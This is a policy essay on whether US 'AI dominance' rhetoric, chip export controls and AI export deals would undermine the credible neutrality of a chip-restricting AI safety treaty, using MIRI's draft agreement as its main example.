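# US "AI dominance" rhetoric and the prospects for a neutral AI treaty

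## What is a credibly neutral AI treaty, and why would it restrict chips?

An AI safety treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the development of AI that might cause harm on a very large scale. None is in force, but researchers have written drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes a full treaty text, under which members could not freely sell advanced computer chips to states that did not join. The United States and its allies control most of the supply of those chips, and since 2025 the US government has said openly that it wants AI dominance, meaning a wide and lasting lead over every other country. A government that could not buy chips because of such a treaty would have to decide whether the restriction was a safety rule or a stronger power's excuse for holding it back.

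A treaty is credibly neutral when outsiders can see that its rules bind every state on the same terms, including the states that wrote them. Whether a treaty that restricts chips could be neutral in this sense depends a good deal on how chips work as a point of control.

### Why chips

Companies train a large AI model by running a huge number of arithmetic operations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it gives useful answers. This takes thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for this kind of arithmetic. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 of them in 2023, and a leading model could need millions by 2030. Chips are easier to track than code, which can cross a border in seconds without anyone noticing. Tens of thousands of chips have to be bought from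 a seller, housed in a building and powered with as much electricity as a town uses.

Very few firms can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the processors at their core, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the production process that most of them use. TSMC in turn relies on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The chips also need a fast type of memory called high-bandwidth memory, and there, as MIRI notes, the market belongs to SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft.)

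This is why people who design AI treaties often focus on hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that inspectors concentrate on tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres. Engineers are getting better at splitting one training run across many sites, so a cheat might never need a single large data centre, but the chips would still have to come from one of a handful of factories.

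China is the country best placed to do without this supply chain, and it is still a long way behind. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from sales figures which chips were inside. They estimated that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit for such comparisons. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, but even the highest figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. This compares two sites, not two countries, but Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites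 likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They attribute Huawei's lag to US export controls, the national rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's disadvantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories make more of it. The supply chain may therefore offer less leverage for a treaty later than it does now.

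### Free-riding, and what chip denial does about it

A free-rider enjoys a benefit without helping to provide it. If a group of countries stops training ever more powerful models, each of them gives up some economic and military advantage, but everyone gets the added safety, including the countries that carried on. Every government would therefore like the others to stop first.

Treaties on pollution have the same problem in a milder form, since one country's continued pollution usually doesn't make the other countries' efforts worthless. The people who want to halt superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at all or nearly all mental tasks) believe that a single successful project anywhere could kill everyone, so in their view one holdout could make everyone else's restraint useless. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain around six months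 before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would last until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years.

Holdouts would do damage well before that. In a post about states outside its proposed agreement, MIRI describes how firms there could undercut competitors that pay the costs of compliance, and those competitors would then lobby their governments against joining. Researchers might move abroad. A member could secretly place forbidden work in a state that has not joined. Members would also have to pay to monitor all of this, and the expense would burden small countries most.

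Chip denial, the refusal to supply AI chips or the machines that make them, slows a non-party's AI development. The effect grows with time because chips wear out and go out of date. Denial also makes staying outside the treaty less attractive than joining. MIRI would add inducements, such as access to the members' data centres for approved uses and help with costs for poorer countries. Trade limits of this sort have precedent outside the military field. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined.

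MIRI's claim that outsiders could hardly hope to make advanced chips assumes a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies. If China joined, denying chips to outsiders would be very effective, and it would affect every country outside the coalition, including the non-aligned states that have committed to neither side. Those states would suspect two large powers of dividing up a technology between themselves. If China stayed out, the restrictions would fall mainly on China, which would suspect a plan to keep it down. China also has its own chip industry and could supply others.

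### What the draft says about members and outsiders

MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would most likely cause human extinction. Their draft treaty is useful even to readers who disagree, because it is unusually specific about who may own what. Scher and colleagues present it as an illustration, call its numbers guesses, and concede that the political will for it does not exist.

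The training limits apply to every member and are measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members may not train any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anything between 10^22 and 10^24 needs prior approval and monitoring. For scale, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 models as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4, that took more than 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the limit.

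Members would also have to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, and put it in a declared facility open to inspection. The number 16 comes from the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which training must be monitored, and about two years to perform 10^24, the level at which it is forbidden. Somebody with a slightly smaller cluster could reach the first level but would find the second impractical.

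Sales are the subject of Article VI, and here the treatment of outsiders is exact:

| Goods | Buyer is a member | Buyer is a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Needs the consent of the governing council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | No restriction under this article | Only with authorisation and tracking |

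A presumption of denial means that officials refuse by default but may make exceptions. The row for other advanced chips covers a great deal of ordinary electronics, because Scher and colleagues define an advanced chip as one made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, a standard that dates from around 2011. A non-party could still rent AI chips remotely in a member's data centre, under monitoring, although the drafters suggest that members could ban this too. If a state or company inside or outside the agreement appeared to be working towards superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, to military strikes. They would have to stop once the coalition certified that the work had ceased.

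All of this would bind the United States. American companies would have to give up the most because they run the largest data centres, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the costs of their plan. These costs are hard to reconcile with the idea that the treaty is a scheme for American dominance.

The agreement concentrates power in the United States and China, the initial members of its Executive Council. The council acts by consensus, so either country can block any decision. The two can amend the text by themselves, while other members can only make suggestions, which the council may ignore. A company in any member state that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Short-notice "challenge" inspections of suspicious sites also need the council's consensus. Read literally,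 this lets the United States and China each block inspections on their own territory, which other members cannot do. The safeguard against cheating by either country is the other's intelligence gathering, so the remaining members depend on the two continuing to distrust each other.

### Credible neutrality

The phrase "credible neutrality" comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020) discusses systems that make high-stakes decisions for large groups, such as markets, elections and blockchains. He calls such a system credibly neutral if people can see from its design alone that it does not favour or disfavour anyone in particular. A rule that pays a fixed reward to whoever does a certain job meets this standard, but a rule that pays Bob 1,000 coins for good work does not, even if Bob deserves the money.

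Buterin argues that neutrality must be credible because people will only rely on a system if they can see that it is fair and that everybody else sees this too. Otherwise, they must worry that the others will abandon it. His four design rules are to keep particular people and outcomes out of the text, let the public check how the system operates, keep it simple, and change it rarely.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues breaks most of these rules. It names two countries and keeps test results on new models secret by default. It has fifteen articles, with further annexes to come, and the head of its technical body can change key limits immediately for thirty days. One defence comes from Buterin himself, who warns against rejecting every arrangement that falls short of perfect neutrality, because some problems need solving but have no perfectly neutral solution. The drafters argue similarly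 that the two countries lead the field, that no agreement would work without both, and that a small council can act fast.

For a treaty between states, it helps to split the idea into three tests.

Whether a treaty has **equal rules** can be judged from its text. The draft's training limits pass this test, but its council seats fail. Even equal limits can preserve unequal starting points. The draft lets members keep running existing models, so a country with far more chips would keep far more of the benefit.

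**Equal application** depends on how officials carry out the treaty, so reading the treaty cannot show whether it is met. Under the same wording, officials can waive a presumption of denial for a friend and uphold it for a rival. Scher and colleagues also allow lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centres, but acknowledge that this could hurt the agreement if others see it as unfair.

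**Motives others can believe** is a requirement that goes beyond Buterin, who wanted a design so transparent that nobody would need to trust the designer. A chip treaty can't fully achieve this, because someone has to judge individual sales and decide when the danger is over, and the draft leaves that second decision open. The more discretion a treaty contains, the more outsiders have to guess at the intentions of the state that holds it, and governments base those guesses largely on what that state has said and done before.

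### One refusal, two descriptions

Suppose a treaty like this takes effect without China. A Chinese cloud company orders 50,000 AI chips from Nvidia, and the US government refuses to license the sale.

An American official could describe the refusal to sell China the chips as enforcement. China has not accepted limits on training, nobody can inspect the data centre where the chips would go, and members have promised not to supply anyone in that position. China can have the chips when it joins. A Chinese official could call the refusal containment, a policy of holding back a rival's power whatever the rival does. The official could argue that Washington was restricting such sales before the treaty, and that the treaty gives it a more respectable reason to do what it already wanted to do.

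Both officials could find support in the drafters' writings. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and CoCom among the precedents for Article VI. CoCom was the committee through which Western governments kept sensitive goods, including semiconductors, from the Communist bloc during the Cold War. They cite precedents only to show that a measure is feasible, but CoCom did not offer Moscow a treaty to join. Scher and Thiergart observe that export controls would make an agreement easier to verify, because fewer governments would hold large numbers of chips. They also observe that if strong controls and good security preserved the American lead, an agreement might not be necessary, at least for a while.

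An observer can therefore learn almost nothing from the refusal letter about whether the motive is safety or dominance. If orders from friendly countries that also stay outside the treaty go through, non-membership was not the reason for the refusal. A government bent on dominance would be very reluctant to order American companies to stop their own training runs above the limit, so it would be evidence of a safety motive if they had stopped, which foreign inspectors could confirm. A list of forbidden goods limited to what large-scale training requires also fits the safety explanation better than one that includes car parts and telephones.

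The best evidence of whether the chip restrictions are enforcement or containment would come from China signing, since containment would by definition continue. Under the draft, a member's orders for AI chips carry a presumption of approval, so if China joined, accepted inspectors and still could not buy chips, the claim of enforcement would be publicly discredited. Restrictions on chipmaking machines would be harder to interpret, because even sales between members need the council's consensus, based on an assessment of the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or later withdraw. The United States could therefore keep blocking ASML's sales to China without breaking the rules, even after China had joined and taken its seat on the council.

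## What has Washington said about AI dominance?

The American record starts under Joe Biden, more than two years before "AI dominance" became an official aim. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, and that this was no longer enough. In technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

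Under the old rule, once American chips were two generations ahead, officials could let a competitor buy the older ones, and the permitted level rose as the technology advanced. Sullivan said the lead should be as large as possible, which sets no upper limit and doesn't depend on anything the competitor does. That position is quite close to containment, although he never used the word.

Sullivan was discussing export controls on chips, however, and he mentioned AI as one of several computing technologies, so the phrase is easy to quote too broadly. He was also a presidential aide with no power to make rules. The Commerce Department made the rules three weeks later, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

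Sullivan's reasons were military and political. He wanted to stop competitors from using American technology "against us or their own people", and he described one competitor as determined to overtake the United States. He did not mention the possibility that humans might lose control of AI. He was also pleased with the effect of export controls on Russia, which he said was using dishwasher chips in its military equipment, and he recommended such controls as "a new strategic asset" for penalizing adversaries. A Chinese official reading this in 2022 could reasonably conclude that Washington now saw chip controls as an effective weapon.

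Sullivan later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the approach in Biden's last two years was to compete "like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the rivalry from turning into conflict. By that account, a government can pursue a very large lead and still negotiate. Biden had also signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and secure development of AI, in 2023, so his administration at least combined its pursuit of a lead with a safety policy.

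### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, an advisory body called the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, meaning AI that matches people across all or nearly all mental tasks. The Manhattan Project was the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

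The commission only advises Congress, and its proposal was not the policy of the outgoing Biden administration or the incoming Trump one. The proposal still carries some weight because congressional leaders from both parties choose the commission's members, and all twelve voted for the report.

The short proposal would have Congress give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI goods a "DX" rating, the top priority in a system that lets government orders go ahead of others at suppliers. The proposal contains no safety condition. It also defines AGI inconsistently, as a system "as good as or better than" humans and as one that would beat the sharpest human minds at every task. Matching humans is roughly what most people mean by AGI, but the second definition is closer to superintelligence.

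Another recommendation in the same report has received less attention but matters more for chip denial. The commissioners wanted the president to set up a task force on ways of "limiting China's access to and development of advanced technologies" that threaten American national security. Refusing to sell American chips to China limits its access, but limiting its development is a broader aim that would also cover chips Chinese engineers designed and built themselves.

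Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who later became a senior State Department official under Trump, told Reuters (in a story carried by ThePrint) that China was racing to AGI in 2024. The commission's published findings are milder. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation, puts the United States ahead in total computing power and AI models, and the United States and friendly countries ahead in advanced chips. It finds that each country has some advantages in data. The commissioners judged China's success in these areas to be mixed. They also documented extensive Chinese ambitions, including state programmes going back to the atomic bomb project of the 1960s, and noted that Chinese leaders already cited foreign "containment" as a reason to become self-reliant in technology.

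The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the nearly 800-page report for evidence that China was racing for AGI, and found AGI mentioned only where the commissioners recommended that America race for it. China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal of world leadership by 2030, but he thought its targets looked like ordinary industrial policy. He compared the commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. His argument is a strong reply to Helberg but weaker evidence about China. A government that had decided to race for AGI might well keep quiet about it, and a plan from 2017 can't show what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed most people's expectations.

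Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They agreed that AI could decide the balance of power, but argued that rivals would therefore try to stop an American crash programme, so a project intended to make the United States safe could provoke an attack on it. A rival would fear American domination if the programme succeeded, and might be destroyed along with everyone else if the Americans lost control of the AI. Data centres on the necessary scale are hard to hide, so the rival could target them, beginning with cyberattacks on the training runs and perhaps ending with missiles.

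These three were not doves. Schmidt's policy group had hosted Sullivan's speech, and the paper supports export controls on AI chips. The doubtful step in their argument is that China would sabotage American data centres. Doing so would risk war with a nuclear power, and a Chinese government might prefer to build faster. Either response would be bad for a treaty.

Two commissioners defended the proposal in an interview with Axios (2025). Asked about the danger of losing control, Michael Kuiken, who had suggested the idea to his colleagues, accepted that there would be risks but wanted the American government to have AGI rather than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, didn't think the new administration was completely opposed to regulation, and was more worried about complacency. Kuiken had told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them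 at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead.

Kuiken's advice is a sensible way to avoid being surprised, but it would justify a race whatever China was doing. A Chinese planner who assumed that America was always further along than it looked would also want a crash programme, and could cite the commission's report in support.

The closest follow-up was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order directs the Department of Energy to bring together federal supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. The commission had made the same comparison, but the Genesis Mission's stated purpose is scientific discovery, and it does not set AGI as a goal.

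The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has meanwhile widened its interests. It made 28 recommendations in 2025, according to ANSI's *U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission Releases 2025 Report to Congress* (2025). In March 2026, its *Two Loops* (2026) still used the 2024 definition of AGI but focused on factories. It argued that Chinese companies can gather industrial data by deploying cheap open models, so even successful controls on training chips might not stop China from gaining an advantage there. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) also covers data and what the commission calls the AI tech stack. It contains 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

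Beijing seems to take the commission's influence seriously. In July 2026 Kuiken led its first delegation to China in seven years, and complained afterwards that many of the meetings it had requested never happened. This account comes from *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a hostile article that draws on Reuters, published by the nationalist Shanghai news site 观察者网. It also quotes Denis Simon, a long-time analyst of Chinese technology, as saying that Chinese officials see the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. People abroad may give less weight than Washington does to the fact that the commission advises but does not make law.

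### Dominance becomes policy

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term. Section 2 makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order binds federal agencies until a president changes it, so it has far more authority than Sullivan's speech or the commission's advice.

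The order is about two pages long and uses the word "dominance" once. Elsewhere it refers to "leadership" or being the "global leader". It doesn't define "dominance" or "leadership", and it doesn't mention China or keeping technology from anyone.

The policy sentence still had practical consequences. Trump had already revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, and officials now had to review everything agencies had done under it, including AI safety measures, for anything that might conflict with or obstruct the dominance policy in section 2. They were then to suspend, revise or cancel those measures, as far as the law allowed.

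It is unclear how much a foreign government should read into the word "dominance", which the Trump administration uses often. There is also a National Energy Dominance Council, and "energy dominance" mostly means producing and exporting a lot of American energy. "AI dominance" could be a similar boast about output. The administration also uses the word in domestic policy. In December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) linked American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". The order's policy section repeats the January formula almost word for word, but the order is aimed at American states. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

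This is a fair reason not to treat every use of "dominance" as a threat to China, but it doesn't apply well to the statements that administration officials addressed to other governments.

Vice President JD Vance gave the first major speech on AI dominance on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He told leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that the United States was the leader in AI and that his administration planned to keep it that way. He argued that onerous regulation would protect established companies and paralyse a very promising technology. He also offered other countries a partnership built on American technology.

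The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The refusal proves little by itself, because the declaration was vague and non-binding, and Britain, which is rarely accused of seeking AI dominance, didn't sign either. Vance's speech is stronger evidence, because he presented safety as a distraction from winning, and his audience included the governments that a safety treaty would need.

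### The race in the Action Plan

Executive Order 14179 called for an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan gives federal agencies a set of recommendations, some of which would need new rules or money to carry out. Three senior officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, signing as national security adviser.

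America's AI Action Plan opens with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He was speaking of new technologies in general, with AI as his example. Unchallenged dominance is a stronger goal than leadership, because a country can lead with others close behind it, but it is unchallenged only if the others can't compete or have given up. Trump left open whether the United States would achieve this by advancing faster or by holding other countries back.

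The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens by describing the United States as in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The public summary on the government's website starts with nearly the same sentence. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio compare the contest to the space race and call the plan a "roadmap to victory".

The plan doesn't define a finishing line equivalent to the Moon landing in the space race. The closest it comes is claiming that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. This is rather different from the commission's race to acquire AGI. An ecosystem grows when other people use it, so the United States would need foreign customers, and the signatories want America to win together with its allies. The need for customers is a reason to sell American technology widely, which is hard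 to reconcile with a simple policy of holding other countries back.

But the plan also explicitly calls for denying adversaries advanced computing power. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a public archive of AI laws and policies, contains the third main part of the plan, on diplomacy and security. That part offers American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It describes denying computing power to adversaries as a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security", openly naming competition as a motive alongside security.

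The plan also accuses adversaries of free-riding on American "innovation and investment". Treaty drafters use the term differently, to mean benefiting from other countries' restraint. If an American negotiator later told China that chip denial was needed to stop free-riding, Chinese diplomats could point out that Washington had already made that complaint about its innovation and investment.

The plan mainly distinguishes between allies and adversaries, and its wording makes clear that adversaries should be denied access. It gives an adversary no way to end that denial, whereas under the draft treaty a country could do so by joining.

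Under the heading "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the plan mentions the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and the bodies that coordinate telecommunications and internet addresses. It says too many of their efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, or have let Chinese companies shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

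The plan recommends staying in these bodies and arguing for rules that favour innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It also supports "like-minded nations" working together on AI. On export controls, however, it recommends agreements among smaller groups of countries so that Washington need not rely solely on "multilateral treaty bodies". A treaty open to every state on equal terms would have to include China, which this part of the plan presents mainly as an influence to resist.

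### What the plan says about risk

The Trump administration also addressed the dangers of AI in its plan. The plan's signatories promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", and several of its recommendations are measures AI safety researchers have long wanted. According to the plan, engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer. The plan therefore proposes a research programme, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

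Federal experts would also test the most powerful models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. The plan would start with American models because they are currently the best, so the dangers found in them probably preview what adversaries will have later. On this view, leading is useful for safety because the leader sees the dangers first. This is one of the better arguments for a lead, although it only works if the leader has time to act on what it finds.

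On biology, the plan proposes requirements as well as research. Scientific institutions that receive federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rather than rely on the institutions' assurances. The plan also calls it essential to work with allies to get such measures adopted internationally. So the administration was willing to propose a binding safety rule and promote it abroad, provided that the danger was concrete and the rule applied to DNA suppliers rather than AI developers.

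The plan sets no limit on how powerful a model may become and has no provision for slowing development if the tests go badly. Much of its safety work would also help the US compete in AI. The plan presents interpretability as a way to make AI reliable enough for defence, and several of the evaluations examine Chinese models, including whether they repeat Communist Party talking points.

A treaty could still use parts of the plan. Under the plan, intelligence agencies are to collect information about foreign frontier AI projects, and the draft by Scher and colleagues depends on the United States and China each watching the other for cheating. Government scientists who know how to test a dangerous model would be useful to any inspectorate. But Washington has shown no willingness to let the results restrict American companies.

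### Rejecting global governance

Kratsios led the American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Paris meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026. He told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and said the administration had already stated this many times (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

One of his reasons was that AI policy should answer to particular people and therefore be local. He also argued that international forums, including a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, kept up an atmosphere of fear that might hold AI back as fear had held back nuclear power. Concentrating on "speculative risks", he said, would entrench the established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. Worst of all, in his view, rules made in the name of safety could increase the danger of "tyrannical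 control".

In New Delhi, Kratsios talked about American leadership, "peaceful competition" and, above all, sovereignty, but never used the word "dominance". He argued that countries should adopt the American AI stack and keep control of their infrastructure and data while their own companies developed. He announced new financing programmes for poorer buyers and a technology branch of the Peace Corps, the US government's volunteer service abroad. He also reminded the audience that Trump had repealed a Biden-era export framework that put countries like India in a "second tier". The speech was a decent sales pitch, but the policy behind it does use the word "dominance", in section 2 of Executive Order 14179.

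Kratsios's speech could cause trouble for a later American government that wanted a treaty. A state that couldn't buy chips because it had stayed out of the treaty would probably argue that the great powers were using speculative risks as an excuse to protect their own companies and keep poorer countries behind. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, made almost exactly that argument to the governments most likely to need it.

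Kratsios objected to bureaucracy, centralised control and the surrender of national self-determination, but he spoke warmly of bilateral diplomacy. A narrow deal between Washington and Beijing that each side verified with its own intelligence might avoid these objections. The draft treaty wouldn't, since its council, foreign inspectors and training limits are the kind of thing he rejected.

### Leading, denying and refusing

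The wish to lead is the least serious obstacle to a treaty. Many countries want to be first in an important industry, and the draft treaty would leave much of the American lead in place because members could keep running their existing models. Stronger versions of the claim are harder to reconcile with a treaty. A government can't pursue "as large of a lead as possible", or an "unchallenged" one, while accepting the same ceiling on training as everyone else, because countries that are behind could eventually reach that ceiling. By signing, the United States would publicly abandon an aim that Sullivan set for chips in 2022 and Trump extended to technology as a whole, and other governments would have good reason to take notice.

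Statements about denying technology to others do more direct damage, because they concern the same chips that a treaty would restrict. An outsider would have to believe that Washington was refusing it chips because it hadn't joined the treaty, and no longer because it was an adversary. Washington would have to deliver chips to a member it dislikes to make that believable, since better wording alone won't be enough.

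American officials have embraced restrictions on sales but rejected the other half of the bargain, the limits that members accept for themselves. A president could reverse that position fairly quickly, although a formal treaty would also need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. The reasons already on record would be harder to take back. Sullivan's speech and the Action Plan both justify chip controls as a means of staying ahead of competitors and protecting national security, not as a way to prevent an AI catastrophe. An American negotiator who offered safety as the reason for the controls would have to explain when the reason had changed.

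## What do US chip sales and AI export packages add to the record?

The Action Plan called for selling American AI to friendly countries and denying computing power to adversaries. Since then the Commerce Department has set up a programme for those sales and written new rules to keep computing power from adversaries. It has also approved the export of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China, which doesn't fit either aim very well. Other governments can count exported chips, so they will probably judge American motives more by these decisions than by speeches.

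### The export programme

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to promote exports of the American AI stack. The stack consists of US chips, data centres, models, security tools and applications, offered abroad as one package. According to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the order aims to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

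The International Trade Administration, a branch of the Commerce Department, began taking proposals on 1 April 2026. Each applicant had to be a consortium, a team of companies that could together supply five layers:

1. hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers and cloud services
2. systems for collecting and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for those models
5. applications for particular fields, such as medicine, farming or defence

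A consortium could apply without a buyer, to have its package listed among those that American officials would show to foreign governments and companies.

The lead company must be American, with no foreign parent. Foreign companies can join, but the programme favours packages in which at least 51% of the hardware's value is American. Americans must also normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. The commerce secretary can make exceptions for a foreign "national champion", which may supply the main hardware or the model, but only in its own country.

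Chinese companies can't take part in the export packages as members, subcontractors or local partners. The ban covers any firm based in, or majority-owned from, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Packages also can't include open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) from such firms, which rules out DeepSeek. The hardware rules are looser. Applicants only have to disclose products from Chinese suppliers, presumably because few data centres are free of Chinese parts.

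Applicants must also name their foreign competitors in each target market. Their case is strongest where a buyer is choosing between American and Chinese technology and Washington could influence the choice. In practice, this directs the programme towards countries that haven't aligned with either the US or China.

Designation, the official term for acceptance, can bring introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. It doesn't guarantee a licence, a loan or a sale. The selection criteria cover cybersecurity and the risk of misuse but set no limit on how powerful a model the buyer may train.

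When the programme opened, Kratsios said it would share a "sovereign AI stack" with the world and cement America's position as the "indispensable engine" of AI for its partners (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports*, 2026). The two goals are hard to reconcile, since a country that can't do without its supplier has given up some of its independence.

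Companies submitted 78 applications by the June deadline (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports*, 2026). The Commerce Department designated the first 33 packages on 16 November (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). One belongs to Salesforce, which sells business software and says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. A second track, for single deals that don't need all five layers, was due to open on 30 November.

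Salesforce's existing foreign business illustrates a worry that Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) raised in June in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They wanted the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If most of the 33 packages turn out to be ordinary sales with a government label, the programme is weaker evidence of a plan for dominance than its founding order suggests.

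The biggest agreement of that month came through direct talks between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) reports that on 23 November the United States agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-run data centres there. Qatar accepted conditions on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and American officials will monitor compliance. A treaty inspectorate would want much the same conditions. The announcement gives far more space to trade, including a $1.2 trillion economic partnership and America's trade surplus with Qatar.

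Executive Order 14434 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" ("SI") in official American usage, and the export programme changed its name to match. The new term covers both Salesforce's customer service software and the hypothetical systems that worry MIRI. An American diplomat who proposed a ban on superintelligence would therefore have to explain how the banned systems differ from the "Super Intelligence" that the Commerce Department has an office for exporting.

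### Penalties for countries that do not cooperate

The Action Plan also recommended pressing allies to adopt American export controls and not to sell adversaries what American companies can't. If allies made such sales anyway, the plan recommended that the United States use the foreign direct product rule and secondary tariffs against them.

Under the foreign direct product rule, American officials can control goods made abroad if the maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. The sale of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need an American licence because TSMC uses American tools to make it. Practically every advanced chip factory has some American equipment, so the rule gives Washington a say over most of the industry. According to Rhodium Group's July 2025 analysis *Back to the Future*, American officials had drafted a measure applying the rule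 to Japan and the Netherlands, both American allies. It would have forced companies there to follow American limits on servicing chipmaking machines at advanced Chinese factories.

A secondary tariff is a tax on imports from one country to punish it for its dealings with another. Trump imposed one on India in August 2025 over its purchases of Russian oil.

The administration made a similar threat about chips in November 2026. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to stop this. Sellers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an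 American arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. Officials decide applications case by case, and the requirement doesn't cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

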